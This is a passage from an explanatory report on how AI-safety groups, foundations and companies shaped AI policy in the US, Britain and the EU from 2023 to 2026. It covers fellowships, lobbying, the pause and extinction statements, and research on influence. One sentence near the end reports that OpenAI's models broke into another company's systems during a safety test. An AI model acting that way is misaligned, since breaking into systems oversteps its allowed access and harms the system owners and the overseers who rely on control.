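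Supporters and critics agreed that the network had filled a gap. Zwetsloot said that offices should have permanent experts, partly so that company lobbyists could not overpower them. He hoped that fellowships would one day be unnecessary. Groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League had also begun to organize, holding a briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2023. Raji thought their alliance was badly outmatched in money and coordination. In Germany, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) still complained of the "outsized resources" behind effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism, a movement to which Open Philanthropy was close, tries to work out how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that the far future should count heavily in that calculation.

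### Compared with company lobbying

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). That is about 31 times the $2.2 million the Future of Life Institute spent on policy work worldwide in 2023. The 2023 grants to RAND, Horizon and the Center for AI Safety listed in the table total about $45 million, roughly two-thirds of what the companies spent.

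Neither comparison is exact, because the companies also lobbied on taxes, competition, privacy and many other issues, and the grants also paid for biosecurity, China studies and technical research. The companies can also spend money on influence in other ways.

The newer AI companies spent very little on lobbyists. OpenAI reported about $260,000 in federal lobbying for 2023, and Anthropic about $280,000. On AI safety, the philanthropic network was therefore probably much larger than the lobbying operations of the two companies that the network's critics worried about most. But the companies' chief executives had little need for lobbyists that year because they could discuss AI with the vice president in person.

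### The networks in 2025 and 2026

Horizon outlasted the administration it first worked with. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed* reports that it had placed more than 150 people by the end of 2025. In summer 2026, it was recruiting through Rutgers University for fellows to start in 2027. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. A one-year placement can therefore have effects long after Horizon stops paying for it.

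Its fellows have worked in both parties' congressional offices. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements with Republicans and six with Democrats. One fellow was placed with Jim Banks, a Republican senator who introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

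Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity that year to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The transfer removed a personal stake that critics had complained about in 2023, but it gave the charity more to gain from Anthropic's success. RAND received another $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

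In Britain, Sunak applied to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic two years after hosting its chief executive at Bletchley Park. ACOBA, the committee that checked former ministers' new jobs, gave its advice on the post in *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

Under President Trump, technology executives have had the more valuable connections. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn 2026) reports that David Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played a key role in the lobbying that delayed the order on testing AI models in May 2026. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, many observers saw the delay and the final order's softer wording as confirmation that leading executives could hold up White House policy.

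## Whether access or the public statements moved governments

Two explanations could account for what governments did about AI in 2023. One is that the pause letter and the extinction statement changed what leaders cared about, and officials then looked for a response. The other is that the organizations' access decided the response, because officials used measures already written by people they trusted. Both could be true, since worrying about a danger and choosing a rule are separate steps.

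If the public statements mattered, leaders should have begun talking differently within days, before anyone could have briefed them on a detailed plan. If access mattered, official texts should contain terms and numbers that the organizations had used earlier, and well-connected proposals should have done better than those that were only famous. Perhaps neither mattered much, because ChatGPT and the AI companies would have led governments to the same policies anyway. ChatGPT's release affected every government, so there is no unaffected country to compare.

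### What leaders said after each statement

The pause letter got little immediate response in Washington. On 30 March, the White House press secretary would not say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate AI, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. When a reporter asked President Biden on 4 April whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. Could be," according to PBS's *Biden says tech companies must ensure AI products are safe*.

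European lawmakers were more responsive. In their letter of 17 April, the 12 Members of the European Parliament promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models". They included the two lawmakers leading Parliament's work on the AI Act and negotiators from several parties, so they were in a position to keep that promise. But they wrote that the arrival of powerful AI, and its rapid improvement over the past year, had made them reconsider their work, and they mentioned the pause letter only after that.

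Leaders reacted faster to the extinction statement. Rishi Sunak shared it online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. When a reporter asked John Kirby of the National Security Council about the warning on 31 May, he replied, "We're taking this extremely seriously," according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). A few days later in Washington, Sunak repeated the statement's comparison when he told Sky News that AI's creators had described risks on a par with nuclear war and pandemics, The Independent reported.

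It is less clear that the statement changed any decisions. Kirby said the administration had taken AI seriously since it came into office, and pointed to a meeting with company heads weeks earlier. In Britain, Sunak had met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement came out. Their joint announcement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), already lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed and describes Britain as well placed to lead international talks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that the three executives also argued that Britain could lead a summit. All three then signed the extinction statement, so Sunak had already heard the warning in person from some of its most prominent signatories.

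British ministers had changed their tone before the statement. In their policy paper of 29 March they called it "premature" to regulate foundation models, and eight weeks later they were discussing existential threats. The pause letter may have contributed. In ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two lawmakers leading work on the AI Act, said that Sunak had begun sounding the alarm in earnest only after the letter, and that until then "everyone was asleep at the wheel" in Britain. Tudorache was defending European legislation against Britain's lighter approach, so he was not neutral. During the same eight weeks, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI, Altman testified to the Senate, and Sunak discussed AI with other G7 leaders. It is impossible to tell from the dates alone which of these events changed the ministers'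 tone.

Britain's AI taskforce also predates the extinction statement. The government gave it £100 million in the spring, mainly to build national capabilities and encourage companies to adopt AI, but by 24 May its remit also included safety. In June, ministers shifted it further towards safety and put the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth in charge. Hogarth had signed the pause letter, as Ritchie and colleagues note, so the letter may have had some of its influence through his government role.

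Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took much longer to respond. On 13 September, 15 weeks after the extinction statement, she quoted it in full and proposed a global scientific panel on AI (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). By then advisers had had plenty of time to suggest ideas. In the same part of the speech, she promised AI start-ups access to European supercomputers. She also urged lawmakers to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, so the statement gave her a new argument for a law she already wanted.

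### How "frontier AI" entered official texts

In spring 2023, British officials wrote about "foundation models" and named their new team the Foundation Model Taskforce. The policy organizations used the same term. In June, Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone called their plan for company reports a "foundation model information-sharing regime".

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* used "frontier" for a narrower group of models. That month, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The British government then renamed its team the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in October it asked companies about "frontier AI safety". The countries at Bletchley Park also used the term in their declaration.

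This is good evidence that outsiders influenced official language, but those outsiders included AI companies as well as policy organizations. Ritchie and colleagues, who trace much of this history, work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, so they have an interest in presenting the idea as a success. Their explanation for its appeal is still plausible: governments could focus on a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies alone. That suited a British government that had promised to avoid heavy regulation.

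Some major policies did not adopt the term "frontier". Biden's executive order covers "dual-use foundation models", and the EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". President Trump's order of June 2026 uses "covered frontier models", but officials choose those models by their hacking ability, so the word now has a narrower meaning than Anderljung and colleagues gave it.

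RAND's acknowledged contribution to Biden's order is stronger evidence of influence than the closest match, the figure of 10²⁶ operations in both *Frontier AI Regulation* and the order. A shared number can be better evidence than shared wording, because two people are less likely to choose the same number by chance. But anyone who wanted a round figure just above the compute used for GPT-4 would probably have chosen 10²⁶, because it was the next power of ten. European negotiators settled on 10²⁵, which covered only a handful of models when they proposed it.

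The extinction statement mostly influenced speeches. Sunak quoted it word for word on 26 October, in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), but the Bletchley declaration a week later did not mention extinction. This is consistent with the statement influencing how leaders described the problem and more detailed proposals influencing what officials did about it.

### Demands with and without access

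The table compares seven demands by how much access their supporters had and how much publicity they got. Both are rough judgements.

| Demand | Access | Publicity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, 2023 | Little | Very high | No government adopted it |
| Monitoring of compute in Britain, 2022 | Evidence to a government review | Very little | The review did not take it up |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models in the EU | Lobbying from 2021 | High after ChatGPT | Part of the AI Act |
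| Reports of large training runs in the US | RAND's help with the executive order | High | Ordered in 2023, revoked in 2025 |
| Government testing of models in Britain | Memos and secondments | High | Voluntary testing since 2023 |
| A licensing law in the US | A private draft, hearings and fellows | High | No law |
| A British law on the most powerful models | Memos and briefings | High | Promised in 2024 but not passed |

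The proposed pause received publicity, but its supporters had little access to officials, and it failed. Compute monitoring also failed in 2022, when its supporters had access but the proposal had no publicity. The three successful proposals had both, which suggests that a proposal needed public attention as well as supporters who could explain it to officials.

The last two demands had both access and public statements behind them and still failed. In Britain, the Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, but Ritchie and colleagues suggest the new government may have held back for fear of losing foreign investment. By December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted an international agreement first.

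The successful demands were also easier to grant. Biden could require reports under an existing law, Sunak could set up a testing body inside a ministry, and European lawmakers could amend a bill they were already negotiating. An American licensing system would have needed a new act of Congress. This difference explains which demands succeeded at least as well as access does.

The pause would have cost companies far more than the other demands. Even a well-connected organization would have struggled to persuade a president to stop the country's leading AI companies, so the failure to win a pause is weak evidence that lack of access was the cause.

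Tracking one demand over time gives a fairer comparison. The Future of Life Institute had long campaigned for EU duties on general-purpose models, but the European Parliament backed them only after ChatGPT and both statements had come out. When lawmakers explained their decision, they cited the technology first, which suggests that ChatGPT was the main cause.

### The pause demand from 2023 to 2026

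Politicians who liked the pause letter mostly replaced its main demand with milder ones. Tudorache called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" and wanted new rules and a summit instead, according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech*. In the House of Commons, the Conservative Damian Collins cited the letter to argue that companies should have to show that their systems are safe.

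When the six months ended in September, the institute's recommendations focused on regulation. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the letter "wasn't just a warning; it proposed policies". Those policies were easier to discuss with a government than a halt was. The letter therefore helped draw attention to measures that had been secondary in its text.

The institute called for a halt again in 2025, in its letter against superintelligence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill goes further than the 2023 letter, which asked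 for only a six-month halt.

Congress has not passed the bill. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

The demand now has sponsors in both houses of Congress, but the 2023 letter may not deserve much credit for that. By 2026, AI had become far more capable, and in July of that year OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a safety test. Legislators then had reasons to act that the letter's signatories could only predict in 2023.

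### Claims of credit and rival causes

The organizations have reasons to overstate their influence, because donors want results. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the pause letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It then lists three developments "since then": a stronger draft of the EU law, congressional hearings and White House meetings. These did follow the letter, but that does not show that the letter caused them.

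The Centre for the Governance of AI is more careful in its annual report, but could still give readers an inflated impression of its influence. The centre mentions its paper on know-your-customer rules for cloud companies and adds that the US government is now exploring such measures, but it links to Trump's order of January 2021, issued more than two years before the paper. It also counts Anton Korinek's appearance at a Senate AI Insight Forum as part of its policy work, although the senators had invited him as a labour economist. Its claim that witnesses cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in both houses of Congress is easier to check, but a citation shows only that a witness found the paper useful.

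Critics can exaggerate the influence of safety organizations. The AI Now Institute argues that worries about extinction "often eclipsed" the harm AI companies were already doing, and that philanthropic and government interest in those worries brought governments closer to the industry. It points out that the vast majority of safety efforts have been voluntary and led by industry, which fairly describes Britain's testing agreements. But companies generally prefer voluntary agreements to laws, so they might have got the same arrangement without help from safety organizations.

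The companies' access is the most serious rival explanation. The companies could meet Sunak and suggest a summit, and they could also block a proposal they disliked. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies. OpenAI and much of the industry opposed it, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to the governor with concerns, and the governor vetoed it. The AI Now Institute contrasts OpenAI's opposition with Altman's 2023 testimony to senators that regulation was essential.

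Officials also had their own reasons. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told reporters that Sunak had made existential risk the subject of the summit to avoid duplicating work in the G7 and elsewhere. Critics thought Sunak was courting technology companies while the economy was weak. A House of Lords committee had already proposed a summit in 2018, five years before the European lawmakers requested one. It was to be held in London by the end of 2019, though its subject was the ethical use of AI.

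The evidence suggests that the public statements made it easier for leaders to talk openly about extreme risks, while access influenced some policy details. The evidence that access mattered is stronger for Biden's executive order than for Britain, where the policy organizations, the companies and the government itself mostly wanted the same things.

### What researchers have found about influence

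Academic studies have not settled whether access or public statements moved governments, partly because many of them examine companies rather than non-profits. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way industry influences policy, 13 named advocacy and 10 named "academic capture", in which companies gain influence over researchers. The counts reflect what experts worry about, not how often each method works. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes a larger project that identified 27 patterns of corporate capture by searching news articles about major AI events, a method that can find only the influence journalists reported.

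Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community in 2024 by observing its online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, according to a summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). They found that close networks and a shared vocabulary gave the community influence, but might also lead its members to think too much alike. The spread of the term "frontier AI" is consistent with this finding. Such observation can show how members reach agreement, but it can't establish whether a minister would have decided differently without them.

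*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) includes a discussion of what researchers in other fields could learn from the safety community. The participants attribute the community's success to practical proposals that governments could add to existing regulation and to structured tests with measurable results. Their opinion supports the access explanation but does not test it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) is closer to the public-statements explanation. It argues that stories about AI risk, including apocalyptic ones, limit what governments consider doing. Neither paper compares what governments did with what they would have done otherwise.

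Experiments with the public give firmer results on a narrower question, whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms, as some critics had argued. In 2023, for example, the journal Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to a reply titled *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

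The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Those ratings did not fall in the larger third experiment. In all groups, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

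These results are good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide. But governments have a fixed amount of staff and legislative time, so the results might not apply to ministers. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Martin wrote that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and had paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws behind everyday theft and disruption.

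Biden's order dealt with extreme risks as well as bias, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. Sunak, who spoke more about extinction, passed no new AI law on either kind of risk. In these two cases, a government's general willingness to regulate mattered more than which danger its leader emphasized.

Extinction warnings also seem to be a poor way to mobilize voters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. If the 2023 statement moved governments, it was probably because of who had signed it, not because voters demanded action.

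### The 2026 statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety issued another public statement on 18 November 2026, this time against a single company. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and some people who want AI to advance faster. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's *AISN #86* (2026).

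In 2023 the center kept its statement general enough for Amodei to sign alongside his competitors. When it later named his company, it gave up that unity but made the accusation specific enough for Anthropic's customers and future investors to act on.

Anthropic's promise to hire an outside auditor followed from the White House agreement the company had signed in September, although the promise came only 15 days after the statement.
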